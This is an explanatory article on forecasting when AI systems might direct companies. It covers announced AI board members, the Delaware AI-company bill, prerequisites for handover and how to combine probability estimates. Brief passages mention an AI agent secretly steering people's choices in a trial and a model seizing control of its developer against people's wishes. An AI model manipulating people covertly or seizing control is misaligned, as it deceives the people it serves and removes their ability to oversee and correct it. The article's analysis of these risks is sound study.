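# Forecasting when AI systems could direct companies' decisions

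## What would count as an AI system directing a company?

Directing a company means setting its strategy, allocating its money, hiring and dismissing its senior people, and answering for the results. People do this work, with more and more help from software. An artificial intelligence (AI) system would be directing a company if it made the decisions that set the company's course and humans rarely changed them. Forecasters need to define this event before they can estimate when it might happen. They usually break it into steps: AI systems become able to do the work, they become dependable at it, owners and boards hand it over, and the law allows it. They then estimate each step and combine the estimates into a probability for each year.

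Deciding what counts is difficult because press releases are an unreliable guide. Companies have been announcing AI directors and AI chief executives since 2014, but most boards that use AI in late 2026 use it as an assistant. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes directors who use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and argue the other side of a deal. Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools) to support its board. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon".

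### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own the company. They vote on a few major matters, most importantly who sits on the board of directors. The board manages the business and can generally exercise all of the company's powers, according to a Singapore Law Watch guide for founders. In practice, the board makes the largest decisions itself, appoints a chief executive to handle the rest, and monitors the results. The chief executive gives managers their own budgets and areas of responsibility.

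Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund that has put an AI system on its board, shows the layers clearly. The government is its only shareholder and, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, approves the development strategy, chooses the directors, appoints the chairman of the management board (the fund's chief executive) and approves results and dividends. The board leads on strategy and oversees the managers. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) lists decisions that the law gives to the board, including pricing shares, transferring 25% or more of the fund's assets into other entities, buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and borrowing amounts worth 1% or more of the fund's equity.

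The same pattern holds one level down, at the state railway. According to a draft listing document, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the railway's board has authority over the development strategy, the business plan and commercial transactions below 50% of total asset value. The fund, as shareholder, generally does not intervene in the board's ordinary commercial decisions.

Lists like these let a forecaster define a major decision in a way that an outsider can check, as one that the law, the charter or the board's own rules reserve for the board or the chief executive. The lists usually include selling a subsidiary, and none includes approving an employee's holiday.

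A board can delegate work to managers, but in many places a director cannot delegate the directorship itself. Kazakh law, as Ospanov notes, forbids board members to delegate their functions to other people. Some companies also admit board observers, who receive the papers and hear the discussion but cannot vote. Bird & Bird's *Investor Directors* recommends an observer's seat to investors because it gives them access without a director's legal duties or personal exposure.

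### Four degrees of AI involvement

AI can enter this structure at any level and with more or less power. Four degrees cover most of the cases.

| Degree | What the AI system does | Observable test | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Supplies analysis or recommendations | A human makes a separate decision every time, and often departs from the recommendation | Any user, by ignoring it |
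| Delegated decisions within limits | Decides a class of cases, up to a set amount or risk | Decisions take effect without a human approving each one, but none is a major decision | The manager who set the limits |
| De facto direction | Originates most major decisions while humans hold the offices and sign | Humans rarely reject or materially change its proposals | The board or owners in law, perhaps at great cost in practice |
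| Formal authority | Holds a legal power to decide, itself or through an entity that it manages | Its decision binds the company without a human's approval | Whoever can revoke the power by legal procedure |

Two numbers are the most useful for distinguishing advice from de facto direction. The origination share, *o*, is the fraction of major decisions for which the AI system wrote the proposal that went forward. The override rate, *v*, is the fraction of those proposals that humans rejected or materially changed. The share of major decisions that the AI system in effect makes is *o* × (1 − *v*). For example, if a company makes 40 major decisions in a year, the AI system writes the proposals for 36 of them, and humans reject or materially change one, then *o* is 90% and *v* is about 3%. The AI system has in effect made 35 of the 40 decisions, or 87.5%.

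The thresholds are a convention. An origination share of at least 80% and an override rate of at most 5% would be a reasonable reading of "humans rarely change them". Thresholds of 60% and 10% would give an earlier date from the same facts.

A small firm may need several years of records before anyone can say much about who directs it. If a company makes ten major decisions in a year and humans overturn none, the underlying override rate could still be as high as 26%, since a rate of 26% would produce ten approvals in a row about one time in twenty (0.74 to the tenth power is 0.05). Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025. If humans overturned none of 79 AI proposals, the upper limit would be about 4%.

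An AI system originates a decision when it picks the question as well as the answer, for instance by suggesting, unprompted, that the company buy a certain rival and ranking that purchase above other uses of the money. If the chief executive asks whether to buy the rival and the AI system replies that the price is fair, the human has originated the decision. A company could therefore report that AI took part in every decision and still have an origination share of zero. Samruk-Kazyna has a target of up to 70% of decisions taken with AI support, but that support could range from light advice to something close to direction.

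An AI system could direct a company even if people can switch it off. Shareholders can remove a board and a board can remove a chief executive, but chief executives still direct companies. Whether the AI system directs the company depends on how often people use the off switch, and whether the company could keep operating the next day if they did.

Formal authority does not fit into the order of these degrees, because it is a legal fact and can differ from how much an AI system actually directs. An AI system could hold one vote among many while directing nothing, or could direct a whole company without any legal standing. The publicised appointments illustrate this difference.

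### What power the announced AI directors held

The earliest well-known case is VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences). Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) records that the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures declared this software an equal member of its board on May 13, 2014. The program scanned a candidate company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL was the board's sixth member, voted on whether to invest in particular companies, and had already helped approve two investments. The firm's spokesman, Charles Groome, said of the software, "It's not what you'd call AI at this stage."

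VITAL's one vote in six gave it little influence. Under simple majority voting, it could change the outcome only when the other five votes split three to two in favour, because the sixth then produced either a majority or a tie. The vote also covered only investments. The lawyer Monica Goyal concluded in *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors* that VITAL could vote if the firm's bylaws allowed it, but could not take on a director's duties or legal responsibilities. Choosing investments is a large part of setting an investment firm's course, so VITAL's role was more than a gimmick, but it fell well short of directing the company.

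Tang Yu has the most senior title of the four but apparently the least influence on strategy. NetDragon, a Chinese developer of online games listed in Hong Kong, named this "virtual humanoid robot" rotating chief executive in September 2022. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm*, places the post at the parent company, but it was at a subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. The work that Cheng describes is administrative. The AI team that includes Tang Yu handled 90% of the company's leave reviews, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and early warnings, and completed around 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. Some of this probably counts as delegated decisions within limits, but none of it is a major decision in the sense above. Yu Le, who headed NetDragon's digital human programme, said that Tang Yu still needed to accumulate data for a long time before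 she could make decisions independently. NetDragon's *Management Team* page omits Tang Yu and lists two humans, Liu Luyuan as the group's chief executive since 2007 and Zheng Yicheng as chief executive director of the Fujian subsidiary.

In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, created the position of AI observer for a system named Aiden Insight. The Abu Dhabi Media Office stated from the start that the position carried no vote. The system's tasks include risk assessment and compliance monitoring, according to Fortune (2024). It first attended a board meeting on May 6, 2024, where IHC says it analysed decades of business data and market trends. Aiden Insight advises the board, and IHC never claimed that it did more. It is also clear who could switch the system off, since G42, the technology firm that developed it, and IHC both belong to the business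 empire of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs IHC.

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is the hardest of the four to classify. It joined the fund's board on September 26, 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced it as an independent digital member of the board "with voting rights", built on a Kazakh language model and drawing on the board's decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's former chief executive, spoke of technology and people "starting to make decisions together". Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

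On paper, SKAI has what VITAL had, over a much wider agenda and at a far larger institution. Other documents make the claim look weaker. Ospanov notes that the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but the fund's own list of eight board members does not count SKAI among the four independent ones. The railway's listing document describes it as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Kazakhstan's financial regulator holds that the appointment breaks the law, which requires directors to be human beings. SKAI also cannot act alone. Ospanov points out that human operators upload its papers, configure its part in meetings and would have to sign its absentee ballots.

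SKAI seems to have acted more like a well-briefed analyst than a director. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes that first meeting. The prime minister chaired it, and SKAI presented procurement figures, including a 75% rise in purchases from domestic producers to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the year's procurement would exceed the plan. The managers left with instructions to support domestic producers more, which was already the prime minister's policy. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* counts six board meetings with SKAI's participation and describes it as a tool for better-informed decisions. Neither account shows SKAI originating a proposal or changing the outcome of a vote. Its role is probably advisory, with a small amount of formal authority that is contested. The government can also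 remove SKAI, since it can dismiss any director early.

So none of the four amounted to AI direction. This offers little reassurance, because companies chose to publicise these cases. A company gains attention by giving a chatbot a formal role, but it would gain much less, and might lose a good deal, by revealing that its chief executive leaves decisions to an AI system.

### The chief executive who approves everything

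In one hypothetical company, a properly appointed human chief executive has the authority to sign binding decisions. Each week an AI system sends the chief executive proposals, such as closing a particular plant, promoting a particular person or raising a specific amount of debt. Over a year it sends 60 proposals, covering every major decision. The chief executive signs them all unchanged, and the board sees only the signatures.

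This is de facto direction as measured by the two numbers, and that seems right even though the chief executive could have refused. The board of an ordinary company can also refuse the chief executive's plans, but it does not run the business just by holding a veto it doesn't use.

A better objection is that the chief executive would also have given 60 approvals if they simply agreed with the AI system. Worse, the AI system may have learnt what this chief executive will accept and propose only that. The override rate would then be zero even though the human's preferences still steered the company. The records would look the same whether the executive was attentive or absent.

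To test whether an AI system is directing a company, the chief executive could write down a choice on a sample of decisions before seeing the AI system's proposals. If the two match nineteen times in twenty, the AI system is saving labour and changing little. If they match half the time and the chief executive signs the AI system's version anyway, the AI system is directing. An auditor could also insert a few deliberately bad proposals and count how many the chief executive signs. Companies rarely keep such records at present, so outsiders will probably be late to recognise when an AI system is directing a company in practice.

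If the plant closure turns out to be a disaster, the chief executive still answers for it. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". De facto direction therefore separates making decisions from answering for them, which company law has always been intended to keep with the same people. Anyone who insists that a director must also answer for the results will not count this case as an AI system directing a company, and will instead be forecasting when AI systems gain formal authority.

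### Which event, and who says it has happened

Even with the degree of AI direction fixed, the date depends on how many companies must reach it and how large they are. If a company of any size counts, the first case might need only one willing person who is the sole shareholder, director and chief executive and who hands the company over to an AI agent. The first company worth over $1 billion would normally need its investors, lenders, auditors and insurers to accept the arrangement. For most large firms to follow, the practice would have to become ordinary.

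A toy calculation shows how far apart these dates can be. Suppose there are 1,000 large firms, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of adopting AI direction this year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one adopts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If each firm's chance then doubles every year, more than half of the firms will have adopted only in the tenth year. If the chance stays where it is, that takes almost 700 years. The same assumption about individual firms thus gives "probably this year" for one event and a decade or several centuries for the other. (Real firms copy one another, so independence is too simple, but the gap does not depend on it.)

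Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has occurred. In March 2024, will_aldred (2024) posted a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, asking when the first company worth over $1 billion, and the first worth over $1 trillion, would be "openly run by an AI CEO". People could dispute the meaning of nearly every word in that phrase, so the resolution criteria have a lot to settle.

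"Openly" excludes a company whose human chief executive signs everything an AI system decides, unless the company admits it. It is also unclear what counts as an admission, which could be a stock exchange filing, a remark in an interview or a leak that the company does not deny. "Run" could mean holding the title, doing the daily work or making the major decisions. An "AI CEO" might share the post with a human, or work under a human who holds it because the law requires one. Market value changes daily, so the rule has to specify whether one afternoon above $1 billion is enough. It also has to specify whether a private company's valuation counts, and whether "company" includes subsidiaries and state funds.

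Tang Yu is a good test of any draft definition. NetDragon openly gave this AI system the title of chief executive, and a national newspaper reported the appointment but named the wrong company. A judge who relied on title and press coverage would have only the share price left to check. The Metaculus question opened eighteen months after the appointment, and its forecasters gave dates decades ahead, so they evidently did not think a title was sufficient.

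A tighter rule for the $1 billion event might require that, for twelve consecutive months, an AI system originated at least 80% of the decisions reserved to the company's board or chief executive, humans rejected or materially changed no more than 5% of them, and the company's value stayed above $1 billion. A regulatory filing, a court record or an independent audit would have to support these facts, and a named panel would settle disputes. This rule would count de facto direction regardless of titles, and would exclude Tang Yu and SKAI. It would miss a company that hid the practice, and the official date could trail the real one by years. Forecasters should therefore say whether their date is for the event or for its proof.

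### Reading a forecast

A forecast of this kind gives a probability that the event will happen in each year. Adding the probabilities for every year up to a certain date gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2055. The median is 2035, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% range runs from 2028 to 2055, with 10% on either side. The probability for 2035 alone might be only 4% or 5%, so the median is not a prediction that the event will happen that year.

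A median alone doesn't show how wide a forecast's range is or how much probability it gives to the event never happening. In late 2024, the community forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* had a median of 2054, with the middle half of the probability between 2033 and 2087. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that the event never happens, the probability that it has happened stays below 90% for every date, so the 80% range has no upper end.

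Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. A single event can't show how well calibrated someone is. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance of happening by 2028 could still be well calibrated if it happens in 2027, so the evidence has to come from their record on many other questions.

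Most forecasts start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequencies or delays serve as a starting estimate. One candidate is the four AI directors announced over eleven years, none of which directed a company. This is a poor class because a true success rate as high as 50% would still produce no successes in four cases about one time in sixteen, and because VITAL in 2014 had little in common with the AI agents of 2026. Other classes, such as the time firms took to hand pricing or trading to software, have more cases but resemble the event less. The choice of class can change the estimate more than any later calculation.

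## What has to happen first?

No reference class fits the whole event well, but some fit parts of it. There are no records of large companies coming under AI direction, but there are many of how long boards took to adopt a new technology or how long legislatures took to create a new kind of company. Forecasters can use those records if they split the event into prerequisites, such as the five listed below. A prerequisite is a step that must happen first on at least one route to the event.

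| Prerequisite | What it means | Evidence that it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | An AI system can run a business well for months or years | AI systems have run several real businesses for at least a year without rescue by people, with results that match those of similar firms |
| Dependability | The AI system stays within its authority, and owners and insurers can bear its errors | Audits find few actions outside its limits, and insurers cover its decisions at a price that firms will pay |
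| Payoff | Handing over brings in more than it costs, including the cost of change | Firms that handed over do better than similar firms that did not, and few of them go back |
| Choice | Owners and boards hand over the major decisions | Board resolutions, or records with a high origination share and a low override rate |
| Permission | The law allows it, or a workable arrangement avoids the obstacle | A statute, or a human-fronted arrangement that courts, lenders and auditors accept |

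How strictly a company needs each of these depends on how it gets to AI direction.

### Three routes

An existing firm can delegate to AI systems in stages, first letting them do routine work, then supervise that work, then decide on budgets and people, and finally set strategy. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) imagine this for the airline Ryanair, with a central AI system that allocates aircraft, schedules maintenance and sets fares while managers write the ground rules. They call the last of their four stages an "autonomous business model", but people still keep strategic oversight, so a company could reach that stage without AI directing it.

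The companies developing the most advanced AI systems are the furthest along this route. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes them handing over to AI the job of carrying out research, then the review of AI agents' work, and then decision-making. The handover of decision-making is the least advanced, and humans still set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model.

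A new firm can start with AI in charge because it has no managers to displace and no old systems to rebuild. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna hires the shop's employees and decides on its stock, prices and daily operations. Swan AI, an Israeli start-up in Bohnsack and de Wet's article, is a weaker example. Its three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue with more than twenty AI agents and no further employees, but the service those agents provide is finding and contacting customers, not setting strategy. Delaware may soon offer AI-run firms a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Fortune (2026) describes it as a separate legal entity in which an AI agent, instead of a person, manages day-to-day affairs.

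Alternatively, human officers can approve an AI system's decisions without changing them, like the chief executive who signs all 60 proposals. This requires no reorganisation. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains the mechanism using the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, so an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it while managers keep the sign-off. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. Judging the agent's influence also requires knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway. If they would have done so half the time, the agent changed roughly a third of the choices.

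The routes can merge. A firm that delegates upward will often end up with an officer who approves everything, because the law requires human officers. The routes are still worth separating because they start differently and face different obstacles.

### Which steps can a company do without?

Competence looks like the hardest step to skip. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains why owners employ managers. An owner could order a buyer to take the cheapest raw materials, but the cheapest supplier may deliver poor quality or be in trouble with regulators, and no list of rules covers every such case. Owners pay managers to use their discretion, and no corporation has yet eliminated it. To replace a chief executive, an AI system would have to do more than follow rules well. It would have to cope with unforeseen events for long enough that its strategy could succeed or fail.

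Some businesses face few surprises, though. Fagan gives the example of a newsletter business in which software compiles each issue from the web, emails it to subscribers and charges them automatically. If the forecast counts companies of any size, the first AI system to direct one might need very little competence.

A rich company can also survive a bad director for a while. Suppose an investment company holds $1.2 billion in short-term government bonds and hands its major decisions to a mediocre AI system. Unless the system does something drastic, the company will probably still be worth over $1 billion twelve months later, which is enough to meet the value requirement in the tighter rule for the $1 billion event. So competence is necessary for AI direction to last and spread, but perhaps not for the first case, even at that size.

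Dependability is a separate step because an AI system can do well on average and still ruin the company. Say it earns more than a human chief executive in most years, but has a 2% chance each year of making an error that bankrupts the firm. Over ten years the chance of bankruptcy is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A family with all its wealth in that one firm might refuse to let the system run it. An investor with a hundred such firms would lose about two a year and might accept that risk, provided the errors were independent. They might not be if all hundred firms used the same model, because one flaw could then bankrupt many of them at once.

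Money can substitute for part of this step. The draft bill for the new legal form, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give each AIC a single owner, who would generally not be liable for what the AIC did as long as it was adequately capitalised. Among other things, the AIC would have to be able to pay its debts as they fell due and hold at least the minimum cash set by Delaware's secretary of state. The bill thus allows for errors by the agent and requires enough money to cover them. Applicants for the trial scheme would also have to show that they can terminate the agent.

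The AI system's dependability matters least in a new firm, because the founder can limit the loss to the money invested. An existing firm puts its assets, staff and loans at risk from the first day. When officers approve the AI system's decisions, they are meant to catch its errors. But if they change almost nothing, they will catch very few, so the system has to be nearly as dependable as if it were in sole charge.

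The payoff matters because most owners want a profit and changing over is expensive. A firm has to rebuild its data systems, renegotiate contracts and perhaps pay off its managers. Cutting the chief executive's salary saves a large company relatively little. Speed could be worth much more. Pistillo and colleagues explain why using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that once most of a process is fast, the remaining slow part limits how quickly the whole process can finish.

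Suppose human decisions take 10% of the time in a process and other work takes 90%. If AI does the other work ten times faster, the whole process takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, and human decisions make up more than half of that. Making those decisions ten times faster too would cut the total to 10% of the original time, nearly doubling the speed. Before any automation, the same change would have cut the total by only 9%. The speedup from handing the top decisions to AI therefore grows as a firm automates the work below them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

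This argument fits software research much better than it fits mining. A mining company waits years for permits and drilling, so deciding instantly to open a new mine would hardly bring the ore up sooner. *What fully automated firms will look like* gives a more general reason to expect a benefit. AI managers could copy and merge what they know, while people need years or decades to learn their jobs. That would help a mining company too, but no firm has shown it at scale.

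Some people will hand decisions to an AI without expecting a profit. Andon Market is an experiment, and the companies that announced AI directors got publicity for it. Where an AI proposes decisions and a person approves them, only the approver has to benefit. An executive who saves four hours a day by not checking proposals is better off even if the shareholders are not.

An AI system could also come to direct a company's decisions through staff approving its output, without anyone ever choosing to put it in charge. *Machine organizations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists three ways in which a developer could come under the control of its own model. The model could seize control against people's wishes. The chief executive could keep the title while the model does the planning and staff approve its output without seriously checking it. Or the board could vote the model in as chief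 executive, which is the only one of the three that requires an explicit choice by the board.

Decision-makers may be unwilling to replace themselves with AI, but *Machine organizations* argues that the people who appointed them may prefer a machine that performs better. This is convincing for a hired chief executive with impatient shareholders, but much less so for a founder who controls the votes or the owner of a family firm. *Ascended economy*, an older essay, imagines corporations that no human owns or controls, with automated investors, governance and labour. Yet its automated fund still begins with a person sending it money. Similarly, Fagan's newsletter could keep running after every record of its owner was lost, but somebody had to set it up.

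This step happens if nobody who has the power to stop AI from directing a company uses that power. That can happen gradually, without anyone deciding to allow it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) cites an international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025 and chief executives used AI more often than other executives did. Using AI is very different from signing whatever it proposes, but the approval route would start with habitual use like this.

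An AI system needs legal permission to hold formal authority over a company. It could direct the company's decisions in practice without that permission, though mostly at added expense. Where the law requires human directors, a human can hold the office and sign, and will probably want to be paid for the legal risk. Legislators could require directors to record their own reasons for each decision, but an AI system could write those reasons too.

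A new firm needs a human at least for the paperwork. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks AI agents could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start a limited liability company, because of the "human touches" in the process. One willing person can supply those. The AIC bill would keep a human or an ordinary Delaware entity as the owner, and would not let one AIC own another. By Quinn's account, the bill was still a draft in November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators to introduce it in 2027. If it failed, a forecast of formal authority in Delaware would have to move back by years, though de facto direction might be delayed very little.

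The bill illustrates the difference between a prerequisite and a step that only speeds things up. A step is a prerequisite only if no company could reach de facto direction without it. A company could get there without an AIC law, a special insurance market, capable robots or public enthusiasm, though any of these would help. Forecasters who treat such a step as necessary, and multiply its probability in with the rest, will forecast too late a date.

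### What depends on what

Better models tend to be both more competent and more dependable, though the two may not improve at the same rate. The financial payoff depends on both, since competence raises a company's income and dependability lowers its losses and insurance premiums. Companies usually choose to let AI systems direct decisions some time after it pays off, but curiosity or habit can lead them to do so sooner. Legal permission can develop alongside the other conditions. For example, Delaware had a draft bill before any AI system had run a large company.

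Competitive pressure makes several steps more likely at once. Pistillo and colleagues think developers hand more work to AI systems partly because they would otherwise fall behind rivals. A scandal would make several steps less likely. If an AI system bankrupted a well-known company, insurers would raise their prices, boards would become more cautious and legislators would have a reason to act, all within a few months. The steps are therefore likely to succeed or fail together, and any method of combining them has to allow for that.

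Competence and choice also depend on each other. Boards want a long record before they hand over decisions, but an AI system can only build one if somebody hands over decisions first. Small new firms are the natural ones to go first, because their founders risk little. But the record takes time to build, however good the system is. If lenders want a two-year record, a model released in January 2027 cannot satisfy them before January 2029, and by then its developer will probably have replaced it several times. The Delaware trial has the same problem, since each test could last up to 24 months. Lenders and regulators would have to decide whether a good record carries over to the next model. If they decide it does not, the wait for a record could hold up large companies long after AI systems were good enough to direct them.

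### Two published accounts of the order

*A brief history of the automated corporation* is a scenario posted in about 2024 on LessWrong and the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), written as a history from an imagined 2041. In the mid to late 2020s, workers consult AI systems more and more, and managers rebuild workflows around what software does well. In the early to mid 2030s, AI systems begin to advise on what to automate next. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032; they have human boards and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management then spreads quickly, and many slow adopters go out of business because they cannot compete on price. By 2041, AI systems essentially run most new companies, though every country except two small ones still requires human boards.

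In the scenario, competence at small tasks is the first of the five prerequisites to be met, followed by payoff. Competition then forces reluctant owners to adopt AI. Permission comes last and makes little difference, because people in the posts that the law reserves for humans let AI do much of their work. The scenario is weakest on dependability. Scandals in 2036 lead the United States and the European Union to make providers of AI services liable for helping firms break the law. There are also large lawsuits, but no insurers or lenders who might have refused the risk beforehand and slowed adoption. The author presents the scenario as one way events could go, not as a prediction.

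*A model of the final phase*, a LessWrong post from the time of ChatGPT-4.5, starts with the leaders of companies that might build superintelligence, the only companies it covers. It proposes that these companies' AIs will take over more and more of the management. The author suggests picturing Grok running Elon Musk's companies and ChatGPT running Sam Altman's, and suspects that this is already half true because such leaders surely consult their own models. In this account, a kind of choice comes first, because leaders habitually ask AI systems for advice before the systems are competent to manage. The post doesn't discuss payoff, dependability or permission, and it doesn't mention boards or investors. It also confuses advice with direction by treating consulting an AI system as halfway to being run by one.

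One commenter on the post tried to specify the competence step by naming three gaps between AI systems and chief executives: staying coherent over long periods, persuading people, and having management experience. The commenter estimated that coherence would take another two and a half years, because it had already been a known problem for that long, and that persuasion would take one or two. The commenter thought AI systems might already have enough experience. The coherence estimate deserves little weight because it relies on a rule of thumb that ignores the rate of progress on the problem.

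Progress at the AI developers so far looks more like *A brief history of the automated corporation* than *A model of the final phase*, although the second is the one about developers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, while senior people kept the consequential decisions. This doesn't rule out the top-down story, because companies log code, but a chief executive who privately follows a model's advice leaves hardly any trace. The 2041 scenario already looks wrong about how quickly research would be automated. It makes research one of the slower areas, but Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, with humans supervising and approving, up from under 1% in February.

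The accounts also disagree about what would be in charge. *A model of the final phase* describes a single AI acting as chief executive. In the 2041 scenario, many specialised systems do the work, and nothing in the company resembles an artificial chief executive. In that case, a question about when "an AI system" will originate 80% of a company's major decisions might never resolve as yes, even if humans there decide almost nothing. Resolution criteria can avoid this by counting the proposals of all the company's AI systems together.

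## How are estimates for the steps combined into a date?

A forecaster has to combine the estimates for the steps into one probability for each year. Simply multiplying them would not work, because some causes affect several steps and companies could take different routes that don't all include every step. The worked examples below use invented figures, so their results are not estimates of how likely AI direction is.

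### The chain rule

Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2035, at least one listed company worth over $1 billion is under AI direction. Call the five prerequisites S1 (competence), S2 (dependability), S3 (payoff), S4 (choice) and S5 (permission). P(S1) is the probability that the first is in place by the deadline. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(S2 | S1) is the probability that the second is in place given that the first is. The chain rule then gives the probability of all five:

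P(all five) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2, S3) × P(S5 | S1, S2, S3, S4)

The rule holds however the steps are connected. If AI systems are competent in 68 of 100 possible futures, and dependable in 51 of those 68, then both steps are in place in 51 of the 100 futures (68% × 75% = 51%). The 75% is a share of the 68 futures in which AI systems are competent, not of all 100.

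The order of the steps does not affect the result, so a forecaster can choose the order that makes the questions easiest to answer. For example, it is easier to judge whether boards would hand decisions to AI systems already shown to benefit companies than to judge whether AI systems would benefit companies, given that boards had already handed decisions to them.

All the steps have to hold for the same company. For example, a permissive law in Delaware doesn't help a willing board in Tokyo. The last factor should therefore be the chance that the law governing the willing board lets it go ahead, which may be lower than the chance that at least one jurisdiction would allow it.

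People are most likely to get the later factors wrong. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which assigns conditional probabilities to the premises of a long argument about AI catastrophe, warns that it may be hard to imagine really updating on the earlier premises. People may then treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Someone asked for the probability of permission "given the other four" factors may give the same number they would have given without that condition.

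### Two worlds

Much of the connection between steps comes from a few shared causes, so suppose a forecaster starts with two scenarios for those causes. In the fast scenario, AI keeps improving quickly and nothing goes badly wrong, and each of the five steps has a 95% chance of being in place by the end of 2035. In the slow scenario, progress stalls or a scandal frightens boards and legislators, and each step has a 50% chance. The forecaster gives the fast scenario a 40% chance and the slow one 60%, and treats the steps as independent within each scenario.

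Before anyone knows which world this is, each step has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. Multiplying the five as if they were independent gives 0.68^5, or 14.5%. The correct calculation works out the answer inside each world and then averages:

P(all five) = 0.4 × 0.95^5 + 0.6 × 0.5^5 = 0.4 × 0.774 + 0.6 × 0.031 = 32.8%

The correct figure is more than twice the other, although both use the same five estimates. Almost 31 of the 32.8 percentage points come from the fast world. The chain rule gives the same total, as long as each factor reflects what the earlier steps reveal about which world we are in.

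| Steps already in place | Chance that the world is fast | Chance of the next step | Chance of all steps so far, including the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 56% | 75% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 82% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 82% | 87% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 32.8% |

Each success makes the fast world more likely, which makes the next success more likely. The fifth step has a 68% chance of succeeding on its own, but a 90% chance if the first four succeed.

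This also explains why a step that looks like a serious obstacle may lower the total very little. Suppose the forecaster decides that lawyers will always find a workable arrangement, and drops the permission step. If the steps were independent, that would raise the total by almost half, from 14.5% to 21.4%. In the two-world example it raises the total only from 32.8% to 36.3%, because if the other four steps are in place, the world is probably the fast one, where permission was very likely anyway.

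The correlation between any two steps in this example is only about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always happen or fail together. If the correlation were 1, the probability of all five steps happening would be 68%, the same as for a single step. So five estimates of 68% are compatible with a combined probability anywhere from 14.5% to 68%, even without counting cases where one step makes another less likely.

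Very competent AI systems might provoke a backlash that makes permission less likely, and the two-world example leaves out this possibility. To include it, a forecaster can add a third world, with rapid technical progress and hostile law, and give it some of the weight assigned to the other two. The weights of three or four described worlds are usually easier to argue about than the correlation between payoff and permission. Five steps have ten pairwise correlations, and few people have a considered opinion about even one of them.

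### When there is more than one route

The calculation so far assumes that a company needs all five steps. An estimate built on a list of premises is a lower bound if the event can also happen when some of them are false, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes about its own subject. For example, AI could direct a company's decisions through the chief executive who signs everything, even without a payoff for shareholders.

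The chance that at least one of two routes, A and B, succeeds is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both). Subtracting P(both) avoids double-counting the futures in which both succeed. Say route A is the five-step route, and route B has a 60% chance of success in the fast world and 5% in the slow one, or 27% overall. Treating the routes as unrelated would give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. If they are independent only within each world, the chance is 41%, because route B mostly succeeds in the fast world, where route A probably succeeds too.

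Shared causes therefore raise the chance that every step on a list succeeds, but lower the chance that at least one of several routes does. A forecaster who accounts for them only when combining the steps will tend to give too high a probability.

### From one deadline to a range of dates

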